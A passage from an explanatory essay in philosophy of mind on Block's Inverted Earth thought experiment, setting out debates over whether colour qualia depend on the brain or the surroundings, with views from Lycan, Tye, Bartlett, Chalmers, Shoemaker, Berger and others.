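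Lycan also suggested that the qualia might change too slowly for the traveller to notice. Someone who sees the same curtains every day, for example, may not realise that they have faded until comparing them with a piece of the original cloth. Block's second reason is that the traveller's memory can serve the same purpose as the original cloth. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that you can remember the colour of the sky on your last birthday, on the one before that, and on the one ten years earlier. The traveller can compare today's sky directly with the sky of his childhood, so the speed of any change in between makes no difference. Block grants that memory can go wrong, but he sees no reason to suppose that it "must go wrong here".

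In 1996 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a version of the argument that makes even fewer assumptions. As Bartlett reports it, the key premise is that the traveller can't distinguish her experiences before and after the move by introspection. If someone told her that she had been moved to Inverted Earth at some point in her life, she couldn't say when. This version doesn't require her to describe how anything looks, so it avoids Bernier's objection that her colour words may have changed their meaning. But someone who learns that their curtains have faded can't say when it happened either. Stalnaker's test is therefore good evidence against a sudden change in the traveller's qualia, but the case against a slow change must still rely on her memory.

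In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain helps to show how much the traveller's testimony counts by comparing him with a counterpart who stays on Earth and remains exactly like him on the inside. After 50 years, both look at a tomato, remember one they saw long ago, and say, "This tomato looks the same way as that tomato looked." They must say the same thing, because what people are disposed to say depends on their internal states. The counterpart is right. Block thinks the traveller is right too, if he means to compare what the two experiences are like.

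A hard-liner will reply that the traveller would have said this whether or not his qualia had changed. His words are a product of his brain, and on the hard line his qualia can change while his brain goes on working as before, so we can't use his words to decide which view is correct. This is true, but much ordinary evidence has the same limitation. You would seem to remember breakfast even if the world had begun five minutes ago with your memories already in place, yet it is still reasonable to believe that you had breakfast. People normally trust memory unless they have a specific reason not to. Lycan and Tye therefore need a specific reason to distrust the traveller's memory of the sky.

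### Memories that would change too

Some philosophers use externalism to explain why the traveller might not notice a change in his experience. Block thinks that the contents of the traveller's mental states, including his memories, change to fit his new surroundings. Suppose that the settled traveller thinks, "The sky looks as blue as it did thirty years ago." By then "blue" means yellow for him, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he is remembering the sky on Earth as having looked yellow. It didn't, so his memory is false. But the present sky also looks yellow to him, so it matches his memory and he doesn't notice that his experience has changed.

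Block heard this reply at a conference in 1995 and wrote the following year that it was "a bit pathetic" to defend externalism about phenomenal character by assuming externalism about the memory of phenomenal character. Lycan responded that if he had begged the question, he was "not alone", because Block had presumed that the traveller has some kind of access to a quality that stays the same over the years, and whether any quality does stay the same is what they disagree about.

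"What he remembers" can mean two things. The traveller remembers *that* the sky was a certain colour, and he can also picture it. Block doesn't object to saying that the content of the first kind of memory changes, but his argument depends on what it is like for the traveller to picture the sky over his childhood home. If this mental image kept its character while the sky in front of him came to look yellow, he could tell that the two didn't match, whatever he called their colours. The hard line therefore requires the character of the image to change along with its content.

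Lycan insisted that he was relying only on the content of memory. Bartlett finds this disingenuous, since the content is irrelevant unless the character changes with it. He also discusses Bernard Molyneux's suggestion for connecting the two. Stored memories aren't conscious, so perhaps the brain can't store an experience as an experience and has to store a description of it. If the traveller then produced an image from the description, the image's colour would depend on what the description had come to mean. Bartlett doubts that these are the only two ways to store an experience. Also, the traveller's brain would produce the image by the same physical process as his counterpart's brain on Earth, so only someone who already thought that phenomenal character was wide would expect the two images to differ.

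If Lycan and Tye offered the change in memory as evidence that the traveller's qualia change, they would be assuming their conclusion. But they can use it to show that their view is consistent. Someone who identifies the phenomenal character of perceptions with wide content will naturally do the same for memory images, so their view predicts that the traveller will notice nothing. Block therefore can't refute it by pointing out that the traveller notices nothing. He can reasonably object that the view is hard to believe, and that only someone trying to save a theory would distrust the traveller's memory.

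Tye tried to provide such a reason from psychology. He cited evidence that people reconstruct a scene when they remember it, so recalling an image is more like making a sketch than taking out a stored photograph. A person's present concepts affect the sketch. The traveller's concepts now come from Inverted Earth, so they might lead him to picture Earth's sky in the wrong colour.

Bartlett accepts the psychology but thinks it shows only that the traveller might misremember, whereas the hard line implies, as Tye himself stressed, that the comparison "must be mistaken". Even if the traveller had photographic memory before the kidnapping, the hard line would still imply that she misremembered every colour. Bain's counterpart on Earth suggests a further problem. She also reconstructs her memories, by the same physical steps and from the same stored traces, and nobody thinks this leads her to picture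 Earth's sky as yellow. If the traveller goes wrong where she doesn't, the cause must be the difference in what their concepts refer to. The evidence about reconstruction then adds no support for externalism about memory.

### What the hard line has to show

Bartlett thinks that all these replies have a more basic fault. He holds that a covariation theorist has to show that the sky would come to look yellow to the traveller, but the replies only give reasons for thinking that the traveller wouldn't notice if it did. In his view, Lycan and Tye think it is enough to cast doubt on Block's case for sameness, although Harman invented Inverted Earth to support a view like theirs.

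Bartlett also objects to Lycan's suggestion that the change might be too gradual for human vision to detect. He asks us to imagine that, before the kidnapping, surgeons upgrade Kay's visual system so that she can detect a very slow inversion of her colour qualia. If the inversion happens, Kay will at some point say that tomatoes look a different colour from before. Something in her body must have changed to produce this remark, so someone who thinks that qualia depend only on the brain can say that this physical change altered her qualia.

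If only Kay's qualia change, the difference between Kay and normal travellers lies in their visual systems, which are inside their heads. If everyone's qualia change and only Kay can tell, Bartlett thinks the change should have the same explanation in every traveller, because the same event, the move to Inverted Earth, caused it. So if physical changes explain it in Kay, they also explain it in the others, who lack the means to notice it. Either way, the case doesn't support the view that qualia depend on surroundings. To support that view, the change would have to be one that no possible traveller could notice, because nothing inside the traveller had changed.

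A consistent hard-liner should reject the assumption that Kay would notice anything. The lenses exactly cancel the colour inversion on Inverted Earth, so her eyes receive the same signals as they would at home. An upgrade could make her more sensitive to differences in those signals, but there are none to detect. If she had stayed on Earth with the same upgrade, she would have had the same brain states and made the same remarks, so she would report an inversion on Inverted Earth only if she would also have reported one at home.

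Bartlett anticipates this kind of answer. He says Lycan can't explain why nobody could notice the change by saying that it lies purely in the traveller's relation to the surroundings, since the thought experiment was supposed to make that claim plausible. The objection is fair if Lycan is trying to prove that the change happens, but less so if he is only explaining what his view implies about Kay. The example does show that a defence of the hard line shouldn't appeal to slow change or limited eyesight. Bartlett remarks in a note that if the change consists only in the traveller's experiences coming to covary with a different colour, it should be impossible to notice however fast it happens. Someone who feels the need to make the change slow therefore seems not to believe that it is purely a matter of surroundings.

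Bartlett is right that replies to Block aren't enough to justify believing the hard line. But to refute the identity claim, Block needs the sameness premise to be true. A reply that removed his grounds for that premise would leave his argument unproven, even if it didn't support the opposite view. Bartlett writes as if Block wins unless the other side can show that the qualia would change, but if neither side can support its claim about the qualia, we don't know whether they change.

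Bartlett answers this too, though more cautiously. Both sides agree that changes in someone's body can change their qualia, but only one adds that changes outside the body can too. He thinks that without evidence either way, we should provisionally accept the smaller claim. This seems reasonable as a tie-breaker, but Block needs much more than that for his refutation. The reluctance of other externalists is perhaps more telling. Burge, who did as much as anyone to persuade philosophers that beliefs are wide, says that representationalism "has long seemed to me to resist belief".

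Lycan offers two positive arguments that qualia are wide, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry itself describes as not very strong. The first is that if representationalism is correct, whatever determines the content of an experience also determines its qualia, and every plausible theory of how states get their content makes content wide. This argument is valid, but it would persuade only people who already had good reason to accept representationalism. The second is that if qualia were narrow, Block's argument would succeed, and qualia would have to be either narrow functional properties or very strange properties, unlike any others we know. Lycan rejects both options and concludes that qualia are wide. But Block allows a third option, that qualia may be physiological states of the brain, which are narrow and need be neither functional nor strange. Lycan admits that anyone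 with a narrow representational theory will also reject the choice between the two.

### Between blue and yellow

When the traveller arrives, the sky looks blue to him, and on the hard line it eventually looks yellow. Tye came to think that he couldn't say how it would look in between. The change would presumably be slow because, as Tye observed, nobody wants to say that a visual state could switch instantly from covarying with blue to covarying with yellow. In a lifetime of 50 or 100 years, the traveller would have experiences throughout a long middle period.

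The table shows what two proposals imply about the halfway point. The third row shows what follows if every hue moves a quarter of the way round the colour circle (red, yellow, green, blue and back to red), in a creature whose colour space is symmetrical enough to allow this. The fourth row shows what follows if each state represents either of the two colours that have regularly caused it.

| | Sky | Bananas | Grass | Tomatoes |
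|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on Inverted Earth | yellow | blue | red | green |
| Content, on arrival | blue | yellow | green | red |
| Halfway, if the hues change step by step | green | red | yellow | blue |
| Halfway, if the content is "either" | blue or yellow | blue or yellow | red or green | red or green |
| Content, settled | yellow | blue | red | green |

The most natural smooth route from blue to yellow is through green. A slow change of this kind would help the hard line in one way. If all the hues moved together, the traveller could go on comparing colours correctly, because the sky would still differ from the grass as much as before. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that a period of unmistakable greenness is hardly plausible. A covariation theory also gives no reason to expect one. The state that the sky causes in him used to respond to blue things and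 now responds to yellow things. It has never regularly responded to green things, so nothing could make it represent green. A route through grey would be no better, since on either route he would spend some years seeing the sky as a colour that it has on neither planet.

The change might instead be sudden. Suppose the traveller's experiences represent whatever has caused them for most of his life, and the scientists kidnapped him at 15. Around his thirtieth birthday, the yellow skies he had seen would begin to outnumber the blue ones. One more look at the sky would then make it, and everything else, appear the opposite colour to him. Defenders of the hard line can't appeal here to how little people notice when things change slowly. Chalmers argues that it is incoherent to suppose someone's colour experiences could switch rapidly without their being aware of it. Bain reports Macpherson's objection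 that a change in what the traveller remembers couldn't conceal a sudden change in what he sees, although Bain thinks externalists can overcome this.

A representationalist might also have a reason to reject the sudden change. Alex Byrne has argued for the supervenience claim from the premise that someone whose memory is working properly, and who has no other relevant limitation, will notice if one experience differs in character from the one just before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that if the two experiences had the same content, the world would seem exactly the same to the person during both, so they would have no basis for noticing a difference. There can therefore be no difference in character without a difference in content. Anyone who uses this argument must say that the traveller would notice a sudden inversion unless his memory was failing.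 The hard-liner could say that it was failing, because its content had switched at the same moment. But this would be a strange failure of memory, since nothing is wrong with the part of his brain that stores what he saw a second ago.

Another proposal is that during the middle period the state represents the sky as *blue or yellow*. This fits a covariation theory better than green does, since blue things and yellow things are the state's two regular causes. The identity claim then requires a kind of experience whose character just is representing something as blue or yellow, and it is hard to imagine what that would be like. A worse problem, also visible in the table, is that the state caused by bananas has the same two regular causes, since bananas are yellow on Earth and blue on Inverted Earth. At the halfway point, both states represent *blue or yellow*. If phenomenal character is content,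 the sky and a banana now look exactly the same colour to him. But he can still tell them apart easily, and his brain responds to them as differently as it did on his first day. Someone could give the two colours different weights, so that the sky's state represented mostly blue and the banana's mostly yellow, but the weights would still have to cross over at some point, where the two contents would be the same.

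Finally, the state might represent no colour at all between losing its old content and gaining the new one. By the identity claim, the traveller would then have no colour experience, yet for years he would go on choosing ripe fruit, admiring sunsets and insisting that he saw their colours as vividly as ever. This is a milder form of the conclusion that Tye had tried to avoid about Swampman. The traveller would also have to overlook two changes instead of one, the disappearance of colour from his experience and its return.

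Tye abandoned the hard line because of this problem, but Lycan thinks the problem isn't special to experience. He points out that we also have no good account of how an ordinary belief would change its content. The traveller's belief about the sky presumably doesn't change from being about blue to being about yellow by way of green. If the lack of an account showed that qualia can't change with surroundings, it would also show that beliefs can't, and externalists about belief, including Block, don't accept that.

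A critic can answer that a belief's content can be divided between two things. In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field developed a theory of *partial reference*, on which a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another. Someone who once knew Margaret Thatcher and has lived for some years near her double might use the name "Thatcher" in thoughts that are partly about each woman. There would be no fact about which of the two he meant, and he wouldn't notice anything odd. In the same way, the traveller's word "blue" could refer partly to blue and partly to yellow during the middle period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this rejoinder and grants that "divided" phenomenology is harder to imagine.

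Beliefs and experiences do seem to differ here. What a thought is about can be unsettled even when everything else about the thinker is settled, because it depends on how we should sort out a long history of causes. An experience of a clear sky in good light doesn't seem to depend on how we sort out that history. Experiences can be vague in some ways, as when someone sees a coat at the edge of their visual field and can't say what colour it looks. But the traveller is looking straight at the sky and can distinguish its colour from every other as finely as he ever could, so his experience isn't vague in this way.

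Some theories on which qualia depend on surroundings avoid the problem of the transition. Block's twin has worn lenses on Inverted Earth since birth, so he never switches from one set of contents to another. A covariation theorist could hold that the causes of a visual state in early childhood fix its content for life. The sky would then always look blue to someone kidnapped at 15, and it would always have looked yellow to the twin, so nobody's qualia would invert unnoticed. But like Dretske's and Tye's replies, this theory gives up the premise that the traveller's contents shift, and it faces the same difficulty about a man whose beliefs about how things look are all false.

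### A comparison that needs no memory

The dispute about noticing becomes a dispute about memory because the traveller has the two experiences decades apart. Showing him a tomato from Earth wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect that it would look quite unlike the local tomatoes through his lenses. Some opponents of externalist representationalism have therefore imagined a traveller who can have both experiences at the same time.

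The traveller belongs to a species with a second pair of eyes at the back of the head. Each pair has its own visual system, and she can compare what she sees through the two. Before she leaves Earth, surgeons put inverting lenses in her front eyes and seal her back eyes shut. She then lives on Inverted Earth for decades. According to a covariation theory, the states of her front system come to represent the new colours, because those are now their normal causes. Her back system has had no visual input since she left, so its states still represent the colours that caused them on Earth.

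A surgeon opens her back eyes and holds a red card behind her while she looks at a green card in front. The lenses make the green card affect her front system just as the red card affects her back system. When asked, she says the cards look the same colour. Yet the front experience represents green and the back one represents red, so the identity claim implies that they differ as much as anyone's experiences of grass and tomatoes. She has both experiences at once and can attend to them for as long as she likes, so faulty memory can't explain why she fails to tell them apart.

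A hard-liner might question how the argument sorts her visual states. If the front and back systems can be in a state of the same type, and green things have been its usual cause for decades, then perhaps both experiences represent green. This would remove the difference between them, and covariation theories are too vague about how to sort states to rule it out. But her back eyes have no lenses and have only ever seen the colours of Earth. It would be odd if they now misrepresented a red card as green because of what her front eyes had been looking at. If the front and back states instead count as different types, she is wrong about whether two of her present experiences are alike. This is a more serious mistake than any the original traveller makes, since he can at least compare his present experiences correctly.

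The same design can also challenge a history-based theory. Suppose the inversion in the front eyes and the sealing of the back eyes are hereditary, and her descendants live on Inverted Earth long enough for natural selection to give the states of the front system the new function of indicating the local colours. The back system goes unused during that time, so selection cannot give it new functions. When a surgeon opens a descendant's back eyes, the two cards again look the same colour to her, but the theory assigns them different contents. Dretske could reply that a visual system unused for so many generations would have lost its functions, as other organs do when a species stops using them. Her back eyes would then represent nothing, and on the identity claim she would have no colour experience through them, although she would still say that the two cards matched.

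## Kinds of content that would stay the same

Suppose that the traveller's experience of the sky comes to represent yellow, and that the sky still looks to him as it did on Earth. Phenomenal character could still be identical with some other kind of content, one that stays the same for all 50 years. This content would have to be narrow, since nothing inside the traveller changes. It would also have to differ between his experiences of the sky and of bananas, which don't look alike to him.

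### Chalmers and modes of presentation

The best-known proposal of this kind starts from Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a name refers to and its sense, or *mode of presentation*. People once called a bright object in the evening sky "Hesperus" and one in the morning sky "Phosphorus", and both turned out to be Venus. Frege held that such names have the same referent but different senses. Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, treats a mode of presentation as a condition that something must meet to be what a thought is about. For "Hesperus", the condition is roughly being the object usually visible at a certain point in the evening sky. If a star had turned out to meet this condition instead of Venus, "Hesperus" would have referred to the star.

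Chalmers calls content *Russellian* if it consists of objects and properties themselves, such as Venus and brightness, and *Fregean* if it consists of modes of presentation. Most representationalists identify phenomenal character with Russellian content. Chalmers accepts that experiences have Russellian content but identifies phenomenal character with representing a Fregean content in the way that conscious perception does. As a first approximation, the traveller's experience of the sky on Earth has the Fregean content "the object causing this experience has the property that normally causes B-experiences in me". B is again the quale that blue things produced in him. Blue is the property that fits this description, but it isn't itself part of the content.

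| | On Earth | On arrival | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of presentation | the property that normally causes B-experiences in me | the same | the same |
| Property that meets the condition | blue | blue | yellow |
| Colour of the sky | blue | yellow | yellow |
| Is the experience accurate? | yes | no | yes |

This view agrees with Block's at every stage about which colour the experience represents and what the experience is like. It also avoids the mismatch that Macpherson found in Dretske's answer, because the traveller's words and experience both come to represent the sky as yellow.

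The years between his arrival on Inverted Earth and his settling in there are also less of a problem. During that time, there may be no fact about whether blue or yellow normally causes B-experiences in him, and so none about which colour his experience attributes to the sky. But the mode of presentation stays the same, so the sky needn't look indeterminate to him. Phenomenal externalists have to say what an indeterminate colour experience would be like, and Chalmers asks whether it would be striped.

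The view also accounts for the two red cards, one seen on Earth and the other through lenses decades later. Both experiences attribute red, but one attributes it as the property that normally causes R-experiences and the other as the property that normally causes G-experiences. The difference in phenomenal character therefore comes with a difference in Fregean content, as the supervenience claim requires.

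Even Swampman can have colour experiences on this view. Brad Thompson, who also defends Fregean content, says that someone's first experience of a colour has a content but is neither true nor false, since no property yet normally causes experiences of that type in them. The same would be true of a newly formed Swampman's experience of every colour, and this is easier to believe than that he has no experiences.

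Chalmers says the phrase "the property that normally causes B-experiences in me" is only our rough description of the condition, and the perceiver doesn't need the concepts in it. This is his reply to the objection that someone looking at the sky isn't thinking about causes or their own experiences. He thinks the condition is reflected in how people revise their judgements. For example, someone who learns that nothing outside them caused an experience will conclude that it was inaccurate.

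This explains how a monkey could have Fregean content, but such content may not capture how the sky looks. Its blueness seems to be a simple quality spread across it, not a property we know only by its effects. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, Chalmers adds a layer of content to accommodate this. He imagines an Eden in which objects have the simple qualities they seem to have, and suggests that our experiences represent the sky as having one of these, *perfect blue*. The traveller's experience would represent perfect blue on both planets. Neither sky has it, but his experience can still be accurate by ordinary standards if the sky has the property that normally causes such experiences. Without this ordinary standard, every colour experience would be an illusion, which was Chalmers's objection in 2004 to theories on which experience represents only such simple qualities.

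### The same look in different light

A more difficult objection concerns *colour constancy*, our ability to see objects as keeping their colours when the light changes. Millar (2013), in *Colour constancy and Fregean representationalism*, accepts that Fregean content can handle inverted spectra and Inverted Earth but argues that it can't handle constancy. In an example he takes from Thompson, you look at white paper in the yellowish sunlight of early morning, and later at slightly yellow paper under a fluorescent lamp. In the right conditions, the two patches match in hue, saturation and brightness, yet you correctly see the first paper as white and the second as yellow. If slightly yellow things are what normally cause this appearance in you, the Fregean condition picks out slight yellow on both occasions, which wrongly implies that your experience of the white paper is an illusion.

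Adding the lighting to the condition doesn't solve this problem. If the condition specifies sunlight in one case and a fluorescent lamp in the other, two experiences with the same phenomenal character have different Fregean contents. If it specifies only "the present light", mistakes about colour become almost impossible. For example, a white object under a hidden red spotlight would cause the experience that white objects normally cause in that light, so you would count as seeing it correctly.

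Thompson makes the condition depend on the whole visual field instead. In the early morning, everything around the paper looks yellowish too, and in such scenes a patch that looks like this usually comes from something white. A carefully aimed spotlight can still fool you, because it doesn't change how the rest of the scene looks.

Millar responds with the example of a white room lit by a diffuse yellow light. You look around, then walk up to a wall until it fills your visual field, and you still see it as white. Someone then repaints the room yellow and puts in a white light, so that the wall produces the same appearance as before. When you look around and walk up to the wall again, you see it as yellow. The whole visual field is the same in both cases, so Thompson's condition can't distinguish them.

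The Fregean could also make the condition depend on your earlier experiences. Millar responds with the example of a cube lit so that its top face can look either darker than the front face or the same colour but in shadow. Someone who has been sitting in the dark might see it one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, even after the same earlier experiences.

Millar assumes that these pairs of experiences don't differ in phenomenal character. He argues that there is nothing more to the colour appearance of each point in the visual field than its hue, saturation and brightness, which are the same in both experiences. But seeing dark paint and seeing pale paint in shadow arguably do differ in phenomenal character, even if someone would choose the same colour chip to match both. A Fregean who takes this view can allow the contents to differ too, but would then need a more complicated condition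 than the one in the table and an account of what the difference in character consists in.

### Shoemaker's appearance properties

Shoemaker also thinks that some content stays the same, but he takes it to concern properties of the object. In papers from 1994 on, he held that a colour experience represents its object as having an *appearance property*, a disposition to cause experiences of that same type. The settled traveller's experience represents the sky as disposed to cause B-experiences, just as it did on Earth. It is still accurate, because the yellow sky causes B-experiences in someone wearing his lenses.

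Levine's fish-headed creatures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, show why someone might want such properties. Their eyes are on opposite sides of their heads, so they never see an object with both eyes at once, and they are born with one eye colour-inverted relative to the other. When a creature has an object on each side and both have the same surface colour, one looks red and the other looks green. The whole species is like this, so it would be arbitrary to say that one eye is wrong. If the two experiences represented only physical surface colour, they would have the same content. Shoemaker can say that they represent different dispositions, and that each object has both dispositions because of a single physical property.

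It is hard to specify in whom the object is disposed to cause the experience. If it is the person having the experience, you and your twin on Inverted Earth represent different properties when you look at your skies, because yours concerns the sky's effect on you and his concerns its effect on him. The content then isn't narrow, and it can't be identical with a phenomenal character that you share. Specifying a community instead leads to the same problem, because the twins belong to different communities. As Chalmers explains, Shoemaker avoids this by appealing to a disposition to cause the experience in at least one kind of creature in some circumstances. The twins can both represent that property, but everything has it, so no colour experience could be an illusion, including the traveller's on his first morning on Inverted Earth.

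Andy Egan suggests that the experience attributes the disposition to cause B-experiences *in me*, a property that both twins' experiences could attribute. Chalmers doubts that there is a single such property. He prefers to put "in me" in the mode of presentation, where it works like the word "I", which different people can use by the same rule to refer to different people. In his view, the experience then represents the object as having an ordinary colour, whereas Shoemaker has to say that the relevant content concerns properties other than colours.

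Appearance properties also raise a worry about circularity. On this theory, an experience has B when it represents a certain disposition, and that disposition is the one to cause experiences with B. The same is true of R and its disposition, so this doesn't explain how B and R differ. Levine thinks the circle isn't vicious. The theory could correctly state how phenomenal character and content go together without explaining phenomenal character in other terms.

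Shoemaker identifies phenomenal character with certain neurophysiological properties, so in principle we could describe the disposition by the brain state it produces, without mentioning "B". This removes the circularity, but it also concedes a good deal to Block, who allows that qualia might be physiological states. On Shoemaker's account, B would be a brain state, and we would need to know which one before we could say what the experience represented.

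### Rey, and what counts as a quality

Rey (1998), in *A narrow representationalist account of qualitative experience*, also relies on modes of presentation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is that a property is always represented under some mode of presentation, and the mode can be narrow even if the property is wide. Many philosophers identify these modes with the causal or functional roles of representations inside the head. If they are right, the traveller's experience represents the sky as blue on Earth and as yellow once he has settled on Inverted Earth, but under the same mode both times.

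Lycan, who wrote the entry, objects that this isn't an account of the qualities we see. By a "sensory quality" he means something like the redness of a patch in your visual field. He takes that redness to be a property the experience represents, as distinct from the way the experience represents it. He says that, if anything, Rey favours eliminating such qualities.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Block's argument concerns what the experience is like, and Lycan allows that modes of presentation may be good candidates for "qualia" in a higher-order sense, which may well be narrow. Rey's theory could therefore answer Block without being a theory of what Lycan calls sensory qualities. But the complaint also has some substance, because redness seems to belong to the tomato you are looking at, and representationalism was attractive partly because it accommodated this. If phenomenal character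 is a mode of presentation, the theory's defenders still have to explain why it seems like a colour of things.

It is also unclear why a role inside the head should count as content. Chalmers's modes of presentation are conditions that the world can meet, whereas a causal role can't be true or false. If phenomenal character is only an internal role, the theory is close to short-arm functionalism. The inverted spectrum is an objection to that view, though Inverted Earth is not.

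Chen makes a related objection to narrow theories that assign content according to a state's psychological role. An experience's phenomenal character seems to be intrinsic to it, whereas its role consists of relations to other things. Two experiences might then share a role but differ in phenomenal character, or the reverse. The traveller's case can't help us decide whether this is possible, because his experience keeps both its internal role and its phenomenal character.

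### Berger's holistic representationalism

The philosopher David Rosenthal starts his account of experience from what creatures can tell apart. Psychologists can test which colours a creature distinguishes and which it treats as more alike, and use the results to arrange the colours in a *quality space*. In the human quality space, red is closer to orange than to green. Rosenthal explains these abilities by positing inner states whose similarities and differences match those of the colours. Berger's *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism* turns this into a theory of content. On this theory, a state represents red if its place among the creature's possible colour states matches the place of red among the colours. When the state is conscious, its phenomenal character is its representing red.

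This theory is *holistic* because what one state represents depends on its relations to other states. On Dretske's and Tye's theories, by contrast, there could in principle be a creature that experiences only one colour. Jesse Prinz objects that people can see a single colour filling their entire visual field. Berger replies that the relations hold between states that the creature is disposed to be in, so it needn't be in several of them at once.

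Prinz also pointed out that hardly any two people distinguish colours in exactly the same way, so on this theory two people would almost never have identical experiences. Berger accepts this but thinks similarity is enough for practical purposes. There are mathematical methods for fitting one person's colour space onto another's and finding the regions that correspond.

Berger identifies each colour with a location in a quality space, and different physical properties can occupy that location for different creatures. Berger doesn't discuss Inverted Earth. What the theory implies about the traveller depends on whether we identify colours using the perceiver's own quality space or a standard one for the perceiver's group.

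While the traveller is on Earth, blue surfaces occupy a certain location in his own space. Once he wears the lenses, yellow surfaces occupy that location, because he now distinguishes them from other surfaces just as he used to distinguish blue ones. His experience of the sky therefore represents the same location at both stages and is accurate at both. But the lenses change which surfaces he can tell apart as soon as they are in, so his experience should also be accurate on his first morning on Inverted Earth, when Block and Chalmers both think he is mistaken. In the standard human space, yellow surfaces have a different location from blue ones, so he misrepresents the sky for as long as he stays, much as Dretske says.

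Either way, the content that matches phenomenal character can stay the same. The more serious difficulty is that Berger's theory needs each colour to have a unique place in the quality space. This seems to be true for human beings, since every quality space that scientists have mapped is asymmetrical. But Block imagined creatures with a symmetrical colour space, in which blue would be related to the other colours just as yellow is. A state's place in that space wouldn't determine whether it represented blue or yellow.

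Berger could say that a state represents blue and not yellow because blue things cause it. But then causes would help to determine content, and the content might shift when the causes changed. He could instead follow Rosenthal, who argues that undetectable inversions of qualia are impossible, and deny that Block's symmetrical creatures are possible. His reply to Inverted Earth would then depend on the same question about colour space as the older inverted spectrum argument.

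### Starting from phenomenal character

Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* think that an experience's phenomenal character gives it its most basic content, rather than being built out of content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that anyone whose experiences were exactly like yours, even a brain in a vat, would share much of what you represent. Charles Siewert argues for a similar conclusion by considering what makes experiences accurate. If it looks to you as if an X-shaped thing is in front of you, your experience is accurate only if something of a suitable shape is there. Any experience with the same phenomenal character could be assessed for accuracy in the same way.

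On this view, the traveller's experience of the sky keeps the same narrow content because it keeps the same phenomenal character. Its content about ordinary colours changes from blue to yellow. Some defenders of the view say this is not content in the strict sense, while others say it derives from narrow content together with the surroundings.

Siewert's argument seems stronger for shape than for colour. If the traveller's experience is accurate under a blue sky on Earth and under a yellow one decades later, its shared accuracy condition can't be that the sky is blue. It must be either something less direct, such as that the sky has whatever property normally causes this kind of experience, or something about a simple quality like perfect blue. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality therefore still need a theory like Chalmers's to specify the narrow content.

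A common objection is that many perceptual states have content but no phenomenal character, because the person isn't aware of them. Uriah Kriegel replies that such states have content only in the sense that it is useful to interpret them as having it. But psychologists explain some behaviour by unconscious perception, and these explanations seem to require that the states have content whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

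Papineau contrasts this approach with the naturalistic one in his *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*. Naturalists explain consciousness in terms of representation, while defenders of phenomenal intentionality do the reverse. They think correlations between inner states and the environment explain only mechanical detection, and that genuine representation comes from the structure of consciousness.

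Papineau takes neither side. In a 2014 paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he says that sensory states do represent colours and shapes, but that the qualities that make up what it is like to have them are narrow properties of the person and aren't represented. On this view, the traveller's experience can come to represent yellow while B stays the same, because B was never part of what it represented. This is closer to accepting Block's conclusion than to answering him. Papineau must then explain why the blueness we are aware of seems to belong to the sky, and he tries to explain this impression away.

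He can still use the representationalist solution to the puzzle about Bertie's green after-image, since he accepts that experiences represent colours. What the experience is like for Bertie is a separate matter, which a materialist can try to explain by the state of Bertie's brain.

### Whether the theory still explains consciousness

A representational theory is *reductive* if it can describe the relevant content, and the way a conscious state represents it, without mentioning what experiences are like, and *non-reductive* otherwise. Chalmers says that a reductive theory must use non-phenomenal terms to explain representation, specify its contents, and distinguish conscious from unconscious representation. Dretske and Tye try to explain representation with their theories of indication and optimal conditions, and to specify its contents by identifying colours with physical properties of surfaces.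 To distinguish conscious from unconscious representation, Tye requires a conscious state to be ready to influence speech and action.

Chalmers gives up the second and third of these aims. He uses phenomenal character to specify both the modes of presentation and the way an experience represents them. He calls the view "doubly nonreductive". The view can't explain consciousness by first explaining content in physical terms, because we have to mention B to say what the content is. Chalmers concludes that neither consciousness nor content is more fundamental than the other.

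Block could agree that whenever an experience has B, it represents its object as having the property that normally causes B-experiences, and still deny that B consists in representing it that way. Chalmers counts two properties as identical if it is impossible to have one without the other, but his argument doesn't depend on this, and he is willing to speak of equivalence instead. If he claims only equivalence, his view is compatible with Block's claim that content doesn't explain qualia.

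Someone who wants a reduction could replace "B" in the mode of presentation with a description of a brain state, as Shoemaker does with his dispositions. A physicalist could accept the resulting content, but the brain state would already distinguish blue-looking experiences from yellow-looking ones without any appeal to content, and a reductive representationalist needs content to make that distinction.

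In *The Two-Dimensional Content of Consciousness*, Prosser offers an alternative that stays close to functionalism. He matches phenomenal character with a content equivalent to what Stalnaker calls the *diagonal proposition*. Roughly, this is the claim that whatever the state represents in the situation where it occurs is true in that situation. By this same rule, the traveller's experience requires the sky to be blue on Earth and yellow once he has settled on Inverted Earth. The rule doesn't mention what the experience is like, but we must still say when two experiences involve the same type of state. If we use functional role to decide this, the theory avoids the Inverted Earth problem but must again deal with the inverted spectrum.

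Berger's theory preserves more of the original aim because it describes quality spaces by what creatures can distinguish, which psychologists can measure without asking what an experience is like. But covariation theories were attractive because they relied on a simple relation between one brain state and one colour, and Berger replaces that relation with a whole pattern of abilities. He also offers a theory only of why experiences have the particular characters they do, and leaves open what makes a state conscious.

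On that last question, Dretske and Tye may have less to lose than it seems. Chalmers points out that they mostly argue that phenomenal character goes with content, and say little to show that a functional role is what makes a state conscious. Tye notes that his requirement gives the right result for blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they can't see. This shows that the requirement picks out the right states in such cases, but not that meeting it is all there is to consciousness. Introspection doesn't show that either, since a non-reductive representationalist can agree that we seem to find only the colours of things when we attend to our experience.

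## Evidence on whether colour experience follows the brain or the surroundings

Nobody can travel to Inverted Earth, so any evidence for the sameness premise has to be indirect. Block relies partly on what the traveller would notice and remember, and partly on the principle that qualia depend only on the brain. In 1994 he wrote that "we can assume" this principle. The philosopher Adam Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, objects that the two sides disagree about this very principle, so Block needs an argument for it. Pautz thinks research on perception and the brain can provide that argument, but intuitions about inverted spectra can't.

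### People who see the same light differently

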